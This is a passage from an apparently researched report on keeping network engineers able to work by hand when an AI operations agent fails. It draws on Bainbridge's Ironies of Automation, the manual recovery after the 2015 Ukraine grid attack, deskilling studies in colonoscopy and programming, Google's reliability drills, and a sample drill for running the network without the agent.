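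For some incidents, the carrier should page a person at once, whatever the agent concludes. The trigger could be a simple measurement, such as the number of customers without service, so that the page does not depend on the agent recognising that it needs help. Tane would prefer the evidence to be ready first, but the agent can keep collecting it while the engineer gets to a computer. At Rogers, staff took more than two hours to reach the operations centre. If an agent had first spent an hour on failed repairs before calling them, they would have arrived an hour later.

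## Keeping the skill to work by hand

When an agent's repairs fail and it calls an engineer, she gets a harder fault than usual, and she may not have repaired anything by hand for months. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft, where computers had taken over routine control and people stepped in when something went wrong.

### The hardest cases for the least practised people

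Bainbridge's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. Operators get whatever is left, which may be an arbitrary collection of jobs that nobody has planned support for.
2. Two of those jobs are watching the automation and taking over when it fails. But even a motivated person can't keep paying attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens.
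3. Skill fades without use. People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they build it by acting and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice doesn't replace this.
4. An operator who has only been watching also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants manually would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.
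5. When the automation fails, something unusual is probably wrong, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators. The paper bases this argument on other researchers' studies and reports no new experiment.

Parts of Bainbridge's argument fit networks better than others. Bainbridge worried about fine physical control, such as moving a process to a new level without overshooting. An engineer who types commands into a router needs little of that skill but must be able to diagnose faults and know the current state of the network. Automation can also make diagnosis harder by compensating for a failing part until it no longer can. For example, a closed loop that keeps steering traffic around a deteriorating fibre may hide the deterioration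 until the other routes are full.

Suppose a carrier has 1,000 faults a year and 14 engineers on its on-call rota. If people repair everything, each engineer handles about 71 faults. If software clears 95% of them, each engineer handles fewer than four, and those will mostly be the difficult ones. (The fault figures are invented.) The carrier may not notice any loss of skill for years, because its engineers learned the work before the software arrived. Bainbridge reported the same concern in 1983 about industrial plants where former manual operators were monitoring the automation, because later generations could not be expected to have their skills.

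### Ukraine: the power came back before the computers

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine. This was sabotage by people, with no sign of AI or of automation failing by itself. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, reconstructs the attack. The attackers used stolen logins to take over control-room workstations, locked the operators out, and used the companies' own software to open circuit breakers at at least 27 substations.

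They also damaged what the operators would need for the repair. They wiped workstations and servers, and overwrote the software in the small converters that passed commands to substation equipment. Even with its computers working again, a control room could not have closed those breakers remotely. CyOTE (2025), a case study from Idaho National Laboratory, adds that interference with a telephone system's backup power supply made it much harder for the responders to talk to each other.

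The companies took their control systems offline and sent engineers to the substations to operate the equipment by hand, which restored power within six hours. Behr and Sobczak (2016) credit the manual controls that the substations still had from Soviet times. The computers took far longer to recover, and the companies were still running their networks with restrictions two months later, according to a US government report that SANS and E-ISAC cite. Customers had power in the meantime because the crews could supply it without the control system.

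SANS and E-ISAC judged that automation had made these three companies attractive targets because it let someone far away open breakers at many substations. They saw nothing specific to Ukraine in the methods, though they expected the effects to differ elsewhere. Michael Assante, who helped write their analysis, told E&E News that after an attack a utility might not know which of its devices it could still trust. He and other experts argued for returning to some older controls.

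Without hand-operated controls, the outage would almost certainly have lasted longer, because the crews would have had to replace or rebuild the converters first, but none of these sources estimates how much longer.

### How far the comparison goes

Carriers have faced many of the same problems as the Ukrainian companies. Rogers's engineers lost remote access, had trouble phoning each other and had to travel to the equipment. In both cases, people also had to use poor information to decide which services to restore first.

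But a circuit breaker is a switch. A person can see whether it is open, and closing it restored supply because electricity was still available on the other side. Even an engineer standing next to a router has to work through its software, and if she enters the wrong settings she can flood neighbouring routers with routes. Working a network "by hand" therefore means that people choose and type the commands while the routers continue to exchange routes among themselves.

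The Ukrainian crews also had an easier diagnosis because they could see what the attackers had done, whereas Rogers needed about 14 hours to find a deleted filter. The Ukrainian case is good evidence for keeping a physical way to operate equipment, but weaker evidence about the skill of finding obscure faults. The accounts don't say how often the crews had practised, so it is unclear how much of the quick recovery came from skill and how much from having the controls.

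If a network's out-of-band access works, an engineer can repair dozens of routers from one place. This is a large advantage over a power grid, where crews may have to drive to substations.

### What researchers have measured

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to measure whether network engineers or site reliability engineers lose skill when automation or AI does their work. The closest evidence comes from doctors and programmers.

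*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths in the bowel, and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

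This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than the AI could explain the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. That difference could be chance, but it could also mean that the patients or the working conditions had changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only this study.

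A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
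| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. The trial could have missed a small effect, particularly among the inexperienced doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. These doctors also had many months to improve through ordinary practice.

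Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. That would reassure a carrier planning to stop using its agent for several months, but it would not help much in an outage, when an engineer who has relied on an agent all week has to switch to working without it within minutes, much as the Polish doctors switched from one day to the next.

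Neither study is much evidence of how well engineers diagnose rare faults. Spotting a growth on a screen is a visual task that these doctors repeated many times a week, while an engineer may see the network's core fail once in a career.

Evidence on learning is stronger because researchers could assign people at random. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a programming library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

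The widest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. How people used the assistant also seems to have mattered. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more skilled ones may have asked better questions.

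The trial lasted about an hour and tested how people acquire a new skill, so it is relevant to the next generation of engineers, who may learn the network with an agent answering every alarm. Debugging is also the skill engineers need most in an outage. The trial can't show that an engineer with 20 years of experience will forget how to read a routing table.

Two further studies suggest that a carrier could easily miss the problem. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people who asked for AI help performed worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and argues that two people can produce the same work with AI while differing in what they have learned. Its evidence suggests that supervised contests without AI can reveal the difference. A carrier that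 looks only at repair times with the agent running couldn't tell which engineers could manage alone.

### How reliability teams practise

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Where that was impractical, they would need a simulator. A simulator can't be programmed with faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of set responses. She called it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

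Google's 2016 handbook on site reliability engineering warns that engineers who spend too long away from live systems become overconfident or underconfident, and discover gaps in their knowledge only during an incident. It therefore recommends making teams small enough for everyone to be on call at least once or twice a quarter.

Google also uses a role-playing game called the Wheel of Misfortune. One engineer plays the person on call, and a colleague describes an outage, often a real one from the company's past. The engineer explains what she would check or change, and the colleague tells her what happens. In the company's annual disaster test, DiRT, some systems are made to actually fail.

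| Exercise | How often | Scope | Published effect on recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel of Misfortune | Weekly, in one Google team's version | One engineer talks through one outage | None found |
| DiRT | Yearly, over several days | The whole company, with both imagined and real failures | None found |
| On-call duty at Google | At least once or twice a quarter for each engineer | Real faults in live systems | None found |
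| Cloudflare's emergency access drill | Once, in April 2026 | More than 200 people | None found |

The case for drills rests mostly on the faults they have exposed and on engineers' experience. Google's handbook claims that engineers with a written playbook repair faults about three times as fast as those who improvise, but it gives no data for this, and the claim is about written instructions rather than drills.

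Role play is inexpensive and puts no customers at risk, so a team can do it every week. It trains people to reason about a fault but, like Rogers's tabletop drills, doesn't test whether they can log in. Teams also need real tests, such as the regular trials of break-glass accounts that Jisc recommends, or Facebook's storm drills.

Tests on live systems can cause outages. Google once blocked access to a single test database to see what depended on it, and key systems stopped working for staff and customers. Engineers ended the test at once, but their first attempt to restore access failed because they had never tried the procedure. Restoring access took about an hour. A company should therefore test how to reverse a drill before starting it, and begin with small drills.

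Engineers can also get practice from everyday work. Suppose the carrier with 1,000 faults a year sets aside for them 100 of the 950 that its software could clear, choosing faults that don't interrupt service. Together with the 50 that the software can't clear, this would give each of its 14 engineers nearly 11 faults a year, or about one every five weeks. If each of those 100 repairs took half an hour longer by hand, the extra time would total 50 hours a year.

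The agent could still diagnose these faults but keep its answer hidden until the engineer has written down hers. She would have to find the error herself, as the programmers without AI did. The carrier would also learn how often the agent was wrong, which it needs to know before letting the agent act alone.

### Too large to run by hand?

Practising manual work may seem outdated, because large networks need more of it than any staff could do by hand. AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records for some services, and Meta carries out more than a million network operations a year, or about two every minute. T-Mobile's software made 30,000 antenna adjustments in one storm.

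The objection holds for running the whole network, but people taking over in an emergency need to restore and maintain only a minimum service, which might be emergency calls, DNS, connections for hospitals and a basic route between the main sites. They can postpone upgrades, new customer connections and repairs to spare equipment. SANS and E-ISAC similarly advise power companies to stop all avoidable changes, disconnect whatever isn't essential, run the network as separate islands if necessary, and be able to rebuild critical computers from nothing.

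Suppose engineers have to visit every site, each visit takes two hours including travel, and the carrier wants service back in six hours, as in Ukraine. One crew can then cover three sites, so a carrier with 40 core sites needs 14 crews, which it could organise with contractors. Covering 10,000 masts in the same time would take more than 3,300 crews, so the carrier must be able to restart the masts remotely or leave them alone.

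Once the core is working, it may not need much attention for a day. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it has 200 links and each fails once in two years. The chance that at least one fails in the next 24 hours is then about 24%, and if one does, the routers can usually find another path by themselves. A nearly full network would need closer attention. Its minimum service has to include refusing some traffic, and the carrier should decide in advance whose traffic to refuse.

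The objection still holds for companies whose basic service depends on constant automated changes. If a cloud company can't keep even its DNS records usable for a few hours without software, drills won't solve the problem. It needs a simpler fallback, such as a fixed list of addresses that engineers can publish by hand.

### A drill for the minimum service

The small carrier with routers in Alder, Birch and Cedar could test its engineers like this, using test traffic so that customers keep their service:

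1. The organiser picks two engineers at random from the on-call rota. They know that a drill will happen that month, but not when.
2. At 2 a.m. the organiser disconnects the AI agent and the controller. For the two engineers, the organiser also blocks the central login server, in-band access, DNS and the company's usual chat.
3. The organiser puts a wrong setting on the Cedar router that stops the test traffic, and hides it among 20 harmless changes.
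4. The engineers reach the routers by the emergency route and freeze all automated changes.
5. They find the bad setting, restore a saved one, and make a test emergency call and load a test web page from each town.
6. They run the test service for four hours without the agent, during which the organiser disables one link.
7. They turn the automation back on in stages.

The engineers pass if the calls and pages work in all three towns within 60 minutes of the first alarm and keep working for the four hours, apart from a brief interruption when the link goes down. They must not use any blocked tool, and when the automation returns, it must not undo their repair. The 60 minutes is only an example, and the carrier should set the limit by how long its customers can safely go without emergency calls. A second team with its own access watches for harm to real customers and can end the drill at any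 time, which the carrier counts as a failure.

The rota has 14 engineers and each drill includes two, so a quarterly drill would take almost two years to reach everyone, and a monthly one seven months. The carrier could alternate the full drill with a shorter version that ends at step 5.

A few passes prove little, because even after four in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as 53%, with 95% confidence. The carrier would learn more by recording how many minutes each step took and what problems came up. It should also record how long ago each engineer last repaired a fault without the agent. If several carriers pooled these records, they could measure for the first time how quickly network engineers lose their skill and how much practice they need to keep it.
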